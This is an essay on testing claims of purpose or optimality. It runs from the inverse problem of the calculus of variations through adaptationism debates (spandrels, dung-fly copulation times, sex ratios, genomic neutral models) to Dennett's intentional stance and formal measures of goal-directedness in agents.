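Helmholtz asked whether equations have a Lagrangian exactly as written, and later mathematicians allowed the equations to be combined using multipliers first. *The inverse problem of the calculus of variations for discrete systems* (2017) gives equations that fail Helmholtz's original test but pass the later one. Gitman and Kupriyanov (2007) explain in *On the action principle for a system of differential equations* that with one coordinate, any law that determines the acceleration from the time, position and velocity has a Lagrangian. Gaston Darboux had solved this case in 1894.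 Each such law in fact has infinitely many Lagrangians, so saying only that a single coordinate obeys some principle of stationary action rules out no law of this type.

In 1931, Harry Bateman found another way to include friction. *Quantization of nonlinear non-Hamiltonian systems* (2025) suggests that he was responding to a remark that systems with friction cannot be derived from variational principles. As *Eisenhart lifts and symmetries of time-dependent systems* (2016) presents the method, Bateman added a second variable, y, and integrated y times E. Varying y gives E = 0, the original law. Varying x gives ÿ − γẏ + ω²y = 0, which describes a partner whose swings widen as the original weight's die down.

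We could multiply the E of any law by a new variable, so this method excludes no law either. The equation for x doesn't contain y, and y = 0 solves the partner's equation, so the weight can lose energy while its partner stays still. This makes it hard to take *Dissipative Hamilton Jacobi Dynamics* literally when it describes the partner as absorbing the energy that the weight loses. *A Time-Dependent Canonical Transformation between Bateman and Doubled Caldirola–Kanai Systems* (2026) lists several descriptions of y, from a real coordinate to an auxiliary variable.

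The claim that a law has a Lagrangian rules something out only when there are at least two coordinates and no added variables. In *Solution of the Inverse Problem of the Calculus of Variations* (1941), Douglas asked when a given family of paths is exactly the set of stationary paths of some integral. He found systems that have no Lagrangian, such as ẍ + ẏ = 0 and ÿ + y = 0, where y oscillates independently of x but drives x's motion.

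Gitman and Kupriyanov give a short proof for this example. The example has two equations, so the multiplier is a two-by-two table of functions that combines them into two new equations. One condition forces both off-diagonal entries to be zero. Another forces the entry that multiplies the first equation to be zero. The first equation then disappears, so the table cannot be a valid multiplier.

*Isotropic submanifolds and the inverse problem for mechanical constrained systems* (2014) reports that no complete classification exists for more than two coordinates. *Variational Inverse Problems for Second Order ODEs with and without Constraints* (2026) develops further methods for the inverse problem.

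Even Douglas's example has an action if we may change the variables. Gitman and Kupriyanov show that an action always exists if we treat each velocity as a separate variable, which turns the law into twice as many equations, none of which contains accelerations. But their construction uses the law's solutions, so we have to work out how the system moves from each starting point before we can write down the action.

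### Whether nature has purposes

Maupertuis thought his principle revealed a purpose. *The Tension Between the Mathematical and Metaphysical Strands of Maupertuis’ Principle* explains that he took it to mean nature is thrifty in everything it does. According to Veldman, this idea requires three things: that action is a resource nature uses up, that nature uses as little of it as possible, and that it does so in every physical process.

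Maupertuis's action is mass times speed, added up over distance. Because distance is speed multiplied by time, this equals mass times speed squared, added up over time. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had held that mass times speed squared is conserved, so d'Arcy asked whether nature saves action or conserves it. Maupertuis's formula also gave no answer for a balanced lever, which doesn't move and so has no action, or for the speeds of two balls after a collision. He therefore minimized a different quantity in each case. D'Alembert called these changes more or less arbitrary.

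Leonhard Euler tried to prove that the principles for rest and for motion were equivalent. One of his premises was that nature intends to be sparing, but the quantity he proved to be least was a constant minus the action, which would make the action as large as possible. Euler replied that the difference between a maximum and a minimum did not matter in nature.

Veldman argues that scientists gave up the idea of a thrifty nature because of all these problems together, not just concave mirrors. A defender could have answered the objection about mirrors by saying that nature economizes whenever a minimum exists. The changes in which quantity nature is said to economize seem more damaging, because a defender who can pick a new quantity for each kind of problem is choosing targets after the fact.

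Others had better reasons for taking purposes seriously. Leibniz, whom *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes, thought we can explain every fact both by its causes and by its purpose, and that purposes can help us make predictions. Max Planck thought the principle of least action came closest of all physical laws to the ideal goal of research. In a 1937 lecture he compared photons to intelligent beings who choose the quickest route to their destination. Feynman joked about the difficulty of explaining how light finds that route, asking whether it smells the nearby paths.

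One reply is that light doesn't need any information about its destination. The action is stationary exactly when the Euler-Lagrange equation, d/dt (∂L/∂ẋ) = ∂L/∂x, holds. For a weight on a spring this is mẍ = −kx, where k is the stiffness of the spring, so the weight's acceleration depends on its present position and not on its destination. *Between Laws and Models* argues that an interpretation in terms of ordinary causes is surely just as good as one in terms of purposes. The equivalence shows that we can do without purposes, but it holds in both directions, so it doesn't prove that the equation is the real explanation and the principle merely a consequence.

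Glick's point about endpoints is stronger. When we use Hamilton's principle to work out a ball's path from a hand to a patch of grass, we supply both endpoints. The principle doesn't imply that the ball was trying to reach that patch. We can check this by knocking the ball sideways in mid-air. It lands somewhere else and does not return to its original course, unlike a guided torpedo or a marble in a bowl. The principle applies just as well to the new path, with a new endpoint.

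A third reply comes from quantum theory. Feynman calculated the probability that a particle gets from one place to another by adding up a contribution from every path. We can picture each contribution as an arrow whose angle is the path's action divided by a tiny constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For a one-gram particle that travels 1 metre in 1 second, the angles for x = t and x = t² differ by more than 10³⁰ radians. Close to x = t², a slight change of path turns the arrow many times, so the arrows point in all directions and cancel. Close to x = t, the action is stationary, so the arrows line up. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argued in 2018 that this explanation completely defeats the interpretation in terms of purposes.

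Glick disagrees, arguing that quantum theory had to agree with the older principle for ordinary objects, so their agreement doesn't establish which explains the other. The arrows also aren't physical waves in ordinary space, so adding them up isn't the usual kind of causal explanation. These objections are fair, but the calculation does explain why the action is stationary and not always least, which the theory that nature is thrifty can't explain.

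Glick also denies that the principle implies purposes, because a path with stationary action isn't the best path in any obvious sense. He thinks light clearly does optimize its path under Fermat's principle, but the circular mirror is a counterexample. He proposes that least action may constrain which laws of motion are possible, as conservation of energy may. Brock and Kampourakis (2022), in *A Justification of Legitimate Teleological Explanations in Physics Education*, similarly appeal to necessary constraints to defend some explanations that mention end states.

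Glick's main reason for treating least action as a constraint is that explanations based on it refer neither to earlier causes nor to a final state that is good for the system. He also points out that the principle survived when Einstein's relativity replaced Newton's laws. The inverse problem makes this less impressive, because physicists kept the principle by changing the Lagrangian, and for a single coordinate some Lagrangian always exists. Planck gave a better reason to admire the principle. In relativity, the action is the same for all observers moving at constant velocity relative to one another. Most Lagrangians do not have this property, so requiring it rules out a great many laws.

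### What a Lagrangian predicts

We can learn a great deal from a particular Lagrangian fixed beforehand, even if we may learn little from the claim that a system has some Lagrangian. Suppose a 1-kilogram weight hung on a spring stretches it by 10 centimetres. The stiffness k is then about 98 newtons per metre. If x is the distance from the new resting position, the simplest Lagrangian is ½mẋ² − ½kx², with nothing left to adjust. It implies that the weight will take about 0.63 seconds to bounce up and down once, however large the bounce, and that the bouncing will never die down.

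A real weight does slow down, so the last prediction is false. We can repair the Lagrangian by multiplying it by exp(γt) and choosing γ to fit the first two swings. If these reach 10 and 8 centimetres, the repaired Lagrangian implies that each swing is four-fifths as large as the one before, so the third should reach 6.4 centimetres. But if the weight loses energy by rubbing against a dry surface, each swing will be 2 centimetres smaller than the one before, and the third will reach only 6. The repaired Lagrangian would then be wrong too, even though we chose γ after watching the weight. Darboux's result guarantees that another Lagrangian fits this motion, at least between one turning point and the next, but we could not have used it to predict the 6 centimetres.

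## Spandrels, dung flies and the testing of adaptive explanations

When a Lagrangian gives the wrong motion, physicists can look for another one. Biologists can similarly replace a failed explanation of what an animal's trait is good for. If antlers turn out not to protect deer from wolves, perhaps they help males fight each other, and if they don't do that either, perhaps they attract females. Anyone who is certain that antlers must be good for something can keep proposing new functions indefinitely.

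The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked this habit in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979). Their title refers to Dr Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that noses exist to hold up spectacles.

### The spaces under the dome

The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on round arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels holds a mosaic of an evangelist, and the figures fit so well that a visitor might take them for the reason the spaces exist. But the builders wanted a dome on arches, and the triangles came with it. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett later objected that builders had other ways to fill such corners, so they may have chosen this shape with the mosaics in mind after all.)

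Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists often made the visitor's mistake by dividing an organism into separate traits and looking for the purpose of each one. If a trait seemed imperfect, the biologists explained this as a compromise with some other useful trait, so the imperfection counted as an adaptation too. The division into traits can also mislead. The human chin, for example, may be only the place where two parts of the jaw that grow at different rates meet.

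One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is a 1976 experiment on bluebirds. David Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked both the dummy and their mates much less after the eggs were laid. Barash concluded that a male guards against rivals only while a rival could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have learned that the dummy was harmless. Barash could have distinguished between the two explanations by showing some males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he did not.

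There is nothing wrong with replacing a failed explanation, since the second one may be correct. The post-hoc target comes in when biologists assume that some adaptive explanation must be right and look only for which one. "This trait is the best solution to some problem" then excludes nothing, because they can choose the problem after studying the trait. Gould and Lewontin wanted them to consider other possibilities as well:

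- Drift: a gene variant can spread through a population by chance, especially a small one.
- By-products: selection for one trait can change another that grows along with it. A tyrannosaur may have found some use for its tiny arms, but that wouldn't explain why they became tiny.
- Constraints: an animal's inherited body plan and the way it develops limit which variants can arise at all.

### What a model has to state

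The biologists Geoff Parker and John Maynard Smith replied to such criticism in 1990. On their account, the builder of an optimality model specifies which options the animal has, which quantity selection maximizes, and what constraints connect the two. The quantity, such as energy gained per minute, is usually a stand-in for reproductive success. Together, these assumptions imply that one option is best. If the animal does something else, at least one assumption is wrong. Comparing the prediction with the animal's behaviour tests the modeller's understanding of the animal, and isn't meant to show that natural selection produces optimal results.

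Particular adaptive explanations aren't empty, because a particular model can fail. But if biologists always respond to a failure by changing the options, the quantity being optimized or the constraints, no result will ever count against the general claim that traits are optimal. That part of the critique stands, and Maynard Smith had already accepted in 1978 that the difficulty of testing was the most damaging of Lewontin's criticisms.

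The concession does little harm to someone who treats optimality as a working assumption. *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith 2001) separates the empirical claim that selection is powerful enough to explain most traits from the methodological advice to begin by looking for good design. (The third kind holds that apparent design is the most important thing for biology to explain.) The advice could be good even if the empirical claim is false. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) likewise defends optimality models without defending adaptationism. But biologists who adopt only the advice can't cite their successful models as evidence for the empirical claim if they never count the failures against it.

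According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, critics such as Gould and Lewontin treat constraints as rivals to adaptive explanations, whereas those who build optimality models treat them as part of the background. Every model needs some constraints, because without them it could count elephants as badly adapted for being unable to fly away from lions. But an animal will look optimal if the modeller adds enough constraints, just as a stone in a pipe with a single exit ends up in the best place it can reach. A new constraint therefore needs support beyond making the model fit.

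### How long a dung fly should copulate

Parker's work on yellow dung flies shows how much a biologist can establish independently. The flies gather on fresh cattle dung, where the females lay their eggs. A male copulates with a female, guards her while she lays, and then looks for another. The longer he copulates, the more of her eggs he fertilizes, but the longer he has to wait for his next mate.

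Most females arrive already carrying sperm from earlier matings, so Parker had to find out how many eggs the latest male fertilized. Parker (2021), in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two "Seminal" Publications*, describes exposing some males to radiation. Their sperm could still fertilize eggs, but those eggs didn't hatch, so he could work out each male's share from the proportion that hatched. On average, the last male fertilized about 80%. By interrupting some copulations, Parker also found that each extra minute of mating gained the male fewer eggs than the one before.

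Rice (2012), in *Optimality Explanations*, sets out the rest of the calculation. Searching and guarding took an average of 156 minutes, so a male that copulates for c minutes completes a cycle in 156 + c. If he fertilizes f(c) eggs per cycle, his rate is f(c)/(156 + c). This rate is highest when

f′(c) = f(c)/(156 + c).

The left side is the gain from one more minute with this female, and the right side is the average gain per minute over the whole cycle. The male should leave when the left side falls to the level of the right. Biologists call this the marginal value theorem and also use it to work out when a foraging animal should leave a patch of food.

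For illustration, suppose a male can fertilize at most 90% of the eggs, and every 11 minutes of copulation halves the gap between his share and that limit. This invented curve roughly matches the 80% that Parker measured:

| Minutes of copulation | Share of one female's eggs | Share gained per hour of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 22.0% |
| 36 | 81% | 25.2% |
| 41 | 83% | 25.3% |
| 60 | 88% | 24.4% |

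The best copulation time on this curve is about 41 minutes. Rice gives the same figure for Parker's model, and *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) gives 42. Real flies copulate for about 36 minutes.

Parker knew how long the flies copulated before he built the model, but he didn't choose the 156 minutes or the fertilization curve to produce that answer. On the invented curve, the best copulation time would have been about 30 minutes if searching and guarding took 60 minutes, and about 50 if they took 300. The model could easily have been wrong by much more than five minutes. In the table, a male that stops at 36 minutes loses only about 0.5% of his rate, which suggests why flies might not match the optimum exactly.

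Researchers still have some freedom in choosing which quantity is maximized. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (Scathophaga stercoraria)* describes a rival model in which males maximize their success per day and have limited sperm. This model implies that larger males should copulate for longer, whereas Parker's approach implies that smaller males should, because they transfer sperm more slowly and take longer to find and keep a female. Simmons and colleagues report that smaller males do copulate for longer, which favours Parker's approach.

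One version of Parker's model failed for very small males, which copulated for much less time than it implied. It assumed that a male's sperm went straight into the female's storage organs and pushed out the sperm already there. Examination of the females' tissues and experiments with labelled sperm showed that the sperm first enter another chamber and the female then moves them into storage. According to Simmons and colleagues, a model with this indirect route came close to the observed times for males of all sizes. The modellers changed a constraint after a failure, as critics would expect, but their evidence for the new constraint didn't come from copulation times.

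A good fit doesn't prove that selection produced the behaviour. Rice argues that a model can give correct predictions without describing what happened, so biologists need separate reasons to believe its assumptions. Parker's measurements support the assumptions about time and fertilization, but they don't show that males once varied in how long they copulated or that sons inherited the difference.

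### Sons, daughters and the number of mothers

A model is easier to test if the best option changes with something an observer can count. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton studied species with local mate competition, in which young males mate where they hatch and only the females then leave. If one mother has laid all the eggs there, her sons compete only with each other, so she should produce just enough sons to fertilize her daughters. If several mothers lay there, her sons can also win mates from other families, so extra sons become worthwhile.

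Suppose two mothers lay 100 eggs each in the same place, and one of them produces 25 sons and 75 daughters. We can score the other by adding her daughters to the females her sons mate with. If she also produces 25 sons, she has 75 daughters, and her sons get half of the 150 females, for a total of 150. With 50 sons she has 50 daughters and her sons get two-thirds of 125 females, so her total is only about 133. With 10 sons it is about 137. A quarter is therefore the best proportion of sons when both mothers use it. For n mothers, Hamilton's formula is (n − 1)/2n, which gives 3/8 for four mothers and approaches one half for large numbers. (In wasps, the way sex is inherited makes the best proportion slightly lower.)

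The best proportion also depends on how many eggs each mother lays. The wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* lays its eggs in fly pupae, and a female can tell if another wasp has already laid there. Suppose the first wasp left 10 sons and 90 daughters. By the same scoring, a second wasp that adds 10 eggs should make them all sons, but one that adds 100 should make only about 22 of them sons. Someone who just fitted a purpose to whatever the second wasp did would have no reason to expect this change in proportion.

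John Werren published data on these wasps in 1980, but biologists have disagreed about how well they fit. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, found one book that praised their "incredible precision" and another that called the fit close but left some of the worst points out of its graph. A third author saw a great deal of scatter. None of them had said beforehand how large a mismatch would count as failure.

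The choice of statistical test can also decide whether an adaptive explanation passes. Hamilton's formula predicts that a lone mother will have no sons, but real lone mothers usually produce some. A standard goodness-of-fit test divides by the expected number of sons, which is zero, so a single son makes the mismatch infinite. The same data could easily pass a test of whether the proportion of sons rises with the number of mothers.

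### Keeping score across many traits

Orzack and Sober wanted to test adaptationism as a whole, and began by separating three claims that people often confuse: that selection played some role in a trait's evolution, that it was an important cause, and that it is sufficient to explain the trait, which is also the best of the locally available options. They define adaptationism as the view that the third claim is true of most traits above the molecular level.

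The sickle-cell gene illustrates the difference. People with one copy have some protection against malaria, but people with two become seriously ill. Selection clearly matters here, but it can't give everyone exactly one copy, because two parents with one copy each can have children with none or two.

Orzack and Sober accept the strongest claim about a trait only if a model of selection alone makes quantitatively accurate predictions by ordinary statistical standards and fits all individuals equally well. They require the equal fit because a population's average can match the model when no individual does. This happens, for instance, if the best behaviour is an even mixture of two actions but half the animals always do one and half always do the other.

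After looking at hundreds of studies, Orzack and Sober found only two sets that allowed both checks. One concerned digger wasps, which either dig their own burrows or enter those of others. The model fitted the mixture of behaviours in New Hampshire, where individual females didn't differ detectably, but it failed in Michigan. The other set concerned 12 strains of the wasp *Nasonia*, each bred from a single female. Most strains changed their proportion of sons in the direction the model predicted, but none matched it closely enough to pass, and the strains differed from one another. Orzack and Sober concluded that selection had been important in these wasps but had not made their sex ratios optimal.

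They proposed that biologists carry out 40 or 50 such studies and count the results. If 45 out of 50 traits passed, they would accept adaptationism. This addresses the habit of replacing failed models, because a trait counts as a failure until someone produces an optimality model that passes, even if a biologist still believes a better one exists.

Several objections concern what the count would show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher argued that optimality models are the wrong way to test whether selection explains a trait, because whether the trait is optimal is a different question. Godfrey-Smith noted that a model with additional causes is usually more complex than one with selection alone, so it may fit better only because it has more parameters to adjust. Rice adds that few biologists, if any, use optimality models to test adaptationism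 in this way.

Brandon and Rausher's point matters more when a trait fails the test than when it passes, since selection could have been the only important cause of a trait that isn't optimal. The test can also be too easy to pass, as it was with shoppers. A biologist who measures only a few animals will have such wide margins of error that almost any prediction falls within them. Orzack and Sober recognized this and asked for standard sample sizes. Choosing the 50 traits fairly is harder, because biologists tend to build optimality models for behaviour such as feeding and mating, where they already expect selection to be strong. Orzack and Sober thought the project might take about ten years, but the encyclopedia's account, from around 2010, still describes very few suitable studies.

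### Selection against chance

Orzack and Sober also warn that a perfect fit is no evidence for selection if a model without selection fits just as well. Geneticists now routinely make this comparison with DNA, starting from a neutral model, in which the frequencies of gene variants change only through chance and the history of the population. According to *Inferring demographic and selective histories from population genomic data* (2025), it is largely established that such processes explain most observed genetic variation.

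Selection and population history can leave similar traces in DNA. Population growth, the removal of harmful mutations and the rapid spread of useful ones can all change how many rare variants a population has. *Population Genomic Scans for Natural Selection and Demography* (2024) reviews methods that search for stretches of DNA that depart from a neutral pattern, and notes that it is often hard to establish whether a whole genome evolves neutrally. Researchers who use the wrong neutral model can therefore mistake the effects of a population crash for adaptation.

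Soni, Terbot and colleagues (2025), in *A whole-genome scan for evidence of positive and balancing selection in aye-ayes*, show how much the neutral model matters. Aye-ayes are endangered primates whose numbers have fallen sharply. The geneticists estimated the population's history from DNA with no known function, simulated that history without the kinds of selection they were looking for, and used the highest simulated score as their threshold. They then scanned short stretches of DNA for balancing selection, which keeps several variants in a population. The top 5% would have given 22,971 candidates, but none exceeded the threshold. For longer stretches, the threshold reduced 2,280 candidates to 163.

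Choosing the top 5% sets a target after the fact, because every genome has a top 5%, even if chance alone produced it. With the simulations, a study can find no selection at all. *Investigating the effects of chimerism on the inference of selection* (2025) applies the same rule to marmosets. The rule is cautious and will miss some real cases of selection, and it is only as reliable as the estimated history.

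Ancient DNA lets geneticists track how the frequencies of genetic variants change. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from the past 18,000 years. They looked for variants whose frequency kept moving in one direction by more than population mixing could explain, and found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection exceeded 99%. They also rechecked 38 places where earlier studies had reported selection, leaving out a group of immune genes. Only 18 passed, and most of the others had probably looked like adaptations because the earlier studies hadn't fully allowed for population mixing.

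These tests can show that selection acted on a variant without showing why. People with two copies of a variant called CCR5-Δ32 are resistant to HIV. An early study dated its rise to the Middle Ages and suggested that it had protected people from the Black Death. Later work moved the date back by thousands of years, and the evidence for selection disappeared. Akbari and colleagues now find strong evidence that selection raised the variant's frequency from about 2% to 8% between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago. That is too early for the Black Death, but the bacterium that causes plague was already present in the region, so they suggest that plague, or some other disease, may still have been responsible. Their test rules out chance as the explanation for the rise, but it doesn't show which disease was responsible.

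## A lectern, a mouse and whether assuming a goal improves prediction

Geneticists credit a pattern in DNA to selection only if selection explains it better than chance does. We can test a claim that a system has a goal in a similar way, by checking whether assuming the goal improves predictions of the system's behaviour. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

### Three stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what an object will do, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what we know about the object's materials, which is how a cook knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that the object will work as designed. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at how it is set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.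 From the intentional stance, we treat the object as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

The intentional stance can be useful even when it doesn't narrow the prediction to one action. In a typical chess position many moves are legal, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. If a player has 32 legal moves and always chooses one of the best 6, an observer who can identify those 6 needs about 2.4 fewer bits to specify each move than one who knows only which moves are legal.

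Dennett also applied the strategy to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician had told him wants to find the best way to ground. This led him to ask whether the strategy would fit anything at all. His example was a lectern in a lecture room, which could be supposed to believe that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and to want above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

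Dennett's answer was that we already knew the lectern would do nothing, and made up a belief and a desire to match. The intentional stance therefore adds no predictive power for the lectern, whereas it is often the only practical way to predict people, animals and chess computers. The lectern's goal is superfluous rather than false, and we learn this by comparing two ways of predicting the lectern, not by looking for a goal inside it.

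### Martians and brokers

Whether predicting something requires assuming it has a goal then seems to depend on who is predicting. An engineer can predict a thermostat without supposing that it wants anything. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who would find people as simple as engineers find thermostats. If the Martians could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street, they would not need to treat brokers as wanting money. Would the brokers then have no goals from the Martians' point of view?

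Dennett replied that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, the Martians can predict every movement of the broker's fingers. But they miss a real pattern if they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

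He also imagined a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. A woman answers the telephone and learns that someone is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, so she asks for a bottle of wine. The human listener predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating a great many physical interactions, including how the car slows down at a junction and avoids a collision. The human's prediction doesn't depend on those details, so it would still hold if the car took a different route or met heavier traffic, much as a marble still reaches the bottom of a bowl after a push.

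### Patterns in the data

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used data compression to explain what it means for a pattern to be real. He printed six frames of 900 black or white dots, all made by a program that alternated ten black dots with ten white ones and then added different amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. When there is little noise, sending "ten black, then ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes far fewer. On this account, data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found it.

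According to a footnote, naming a frame "F" doesn't reduce its description to one letter. The sender and receiver need names for all 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so the names have to be about as long as the frames themselves. For the same reason, naming a run of coin flips as a mind's target didn't shorten the description of the flips.

Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule, as a case in which the physics is fully known. People have worked out how to build a computer from patterns in the grid, and such a computer could play chess. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells for a few hundred thousand steps, but it would be far quicker to read off the chess position and look for a good move. The quicker method will sometimes be wrong, because the chess program may be poor or stray cells may break the machine.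 Assuming a goal here greatly reduces the work of prediction but does not make it more accurate.

The observer still has some freedom in choosing a pattern. Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a frame. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and allows for few. Both can get rich from their bets. They could likewise predict a person's behaviour from two different sets of beliefs and desires, disagree about what the person will do on some important occasion, and do equally well in the long run. Dennett accepted that there need be no deeper fact about which set is the real one, and that the choice would be up to the observer.

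In *Is any pattern nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) argues that this kind of criterion is too weak to exclude anything. Data can be divided into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways, and he argues that if any pattern is real, all of them must be. But even if patterns are equally real, they can differ greatly in usefulness. A pattern that leaves nearly everything to noise saves almost no bits, and nobody can make money by betting on it. Dennett says that people have got rich by selling astrology's patterns but never by betting on them. An observer may choose between two systems that win bets, but can't make a losing system win.

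### A mouse and its cheese

Predictive leverage is how much better we can predict a system by assuming a goal than by using the best description that assumes none. One way to measure it is to give each forecast a score of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the forecast gave to what happened, so that better forecasts get lower scores.

Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right 100 times and reaches the cheese 90 times. Someone who gives each side a 50% chance needs 1 bit to encode each choice, or 100 bits in total. Someone who assumes that the mouse wants cheese, and gives the side with the cheese a 90% chance, needs 0.15 bits for each success and 3.32 for each failure, or about 47 bits in total.

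The saving of 53 bits counts as leverage only if guessing is the best alternative to assuming a goal, and it may not be. If the cheese was always on the right, then "it goes right 90% of the time" also takes 47 bits. Assuming a goal adds nothing to this description, just as assuming the lectern has a desire adds nothing to "it stays put". Now suppose the cheese was on each side 50 times and the mouse found it 45 times on each. The mouse then went right on exactly half its choices, so a forecast based on how often it goes right needs 100 bits again. A forecast that assumes the goal still needs only 47, so here the goal does improve prediction.

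We chose the figure of 90% after seeing the results, but this makes little difference. A forecaster who starts with no idea how reliable the mouse is, and learns from each choice, needs about 51 bits instead of 47. If cheese was one of four possible targets, specifying it takes 2 more bits. But if any list of 100 turns may be a target, specifying the list takes 100 bits, so assuming a goal no longer saves anything.

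A reflex is a better alternative to the goal explanation than habit is. A mouse with the reflex "turn towards the smell of cheese" would make the same choices as one that wanted cheese, so the reflex explanation also takes 47 bits. Moving the cheese rules out a preference for the right but not a reflex. To rule out the reflex, we have to make the mouse use different means to the same end.

We could put a barrier in front of the cheese on half the trials, so that the mouse has to move away from the cheese first to reach it. If the mouse still gets there 90% of the time, it turns towards the smell on only half of all trials, and we need 100 bits to record its turns using a forecast from the simple reflex. Someone can add "unless there is a barrier" to the reflex, but they would need another clause for each new obstacle we add, such as a ladder or a door that opens only from the far side. We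 can keep using "it wants the cheese" without making it longer.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg turned this comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a device by a rule that gives its output for each input, and an agent by the function it optimizes. They accept that one can describe any system either way and ask which description is better. Newton's laws are better for a thrown stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way. Part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo chooses good moves without looking ahead. Describing that part as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while describing it as an agent takes only "it wants to win at Go".

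Let M_d be the probability of the observed actions, averaged over all the devices under consideration, and let M_g be the same average for agents. Each average gives more weight to descriptions that seemed more likely beforehand. If devices and agents start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Averaging over goals protects against targets chosen after the fact, because each goal's weight is set before anyone sees the actions. Even a goal that fits the actions perfectly contributes only in proportion to that weight.

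The researchers tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device responds to which of six things is in the next cell and which of four moves it made last. That makes 24 situations with four possible actions in each, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) different devices. If a situation has come up n times and the device took the same action each time, that situation contributes a probability of 6/((n+1)(n+2)(n+3)). For one occurrence this is 1/4, the same as random guessing. For six it is 1/84, compared with 1/4,096 for random guessing.

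Each agent wants one of the four balloons. It takes a step on a shortest route with probability 1 − ε and a wrong step otherwise. Averaging over every ε from 0 to 1 gives T steps with k mistakes the probability

1/[(T + 1) · C(T, k)] · (1/3)ᵏ,

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose which k steps are mistakes, and the factor of 1/3 is there because each mistake could be any of three wrong moves. (This assumes one best move at each step.) For a mouse with two options the last factor disappears, and 100 steps with 10 mistakes cost the 51 bits mentioned above.

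Converted into bits, the results were as follows, with lower numbers better:

| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 121 | 104 |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

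The straight run favours an agent by more than 900 to 1. The clumsy route favours one even more strongly, because the balloon was hard to reach and a device would be unlikely to reach it. For the triangle in the second row, a simple reflex predicts its movement much better than assuming it wants to avoid walls.

For the triangle that changed balloons, the researchers used a model that allows changes of goal but makes them less likely as time goes on. Without goal changes, the agent model needs 133 bits, more than the device model. If the agent could switch goals at every step without penalty, it could fit almost any route, so the penalty matters as much as allowing the switches.

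In the last row, both descriptions do worse than random guessing, which takes 200 bits for 100 steps with four possible moves. The formula still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because devices and agents are the only options it includes. A high probability for either one therefore doesn't mean that the description predicts well.

The comparison also favored the agents, which have a map of the grid and a method for finding routes, while the devices detect only the next cell. A device with access to its position could have stored the route to the balloon, and might have reversed the agents' 10-bit lead.

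One could allow every computable device and give each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits. But a device's program can contain a route planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of the planner to the description, so the agent description's lead can never exceed that fixed number of bits, however long we watch.

*Agents and Devices* considers penalizing programs for computing time as well, which imposes a large penalty on devices with a built-in planner. The agents' planning isn't penalized, so this creates the opposite problem, that everything may look like an agent. The paper suggests giving agents less weight, for example by weighting a utility function of length ℓ by 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). That may work, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether to double the exponent or triple it.

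### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A system may be more or less goal-directed, so a score could be better than two categories. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose one, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their main example is also a mouse, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right.

We start with a utility function U and a level of success, and ask what behaviour to expect. Their answer is the most random behaviour that achieves that level, because anything less random would add assumptions. For a single decision, this behaviour gives action d in situation s the probability

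π_β(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β·E[U | d′, s]),

where the sum runs over all available actions d′. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes almost certain, and a negative β favours bad actions. The score of a policy π with n available actions is its improvement over uniform guessing at the best value of β:

MEG = max over β of E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)].

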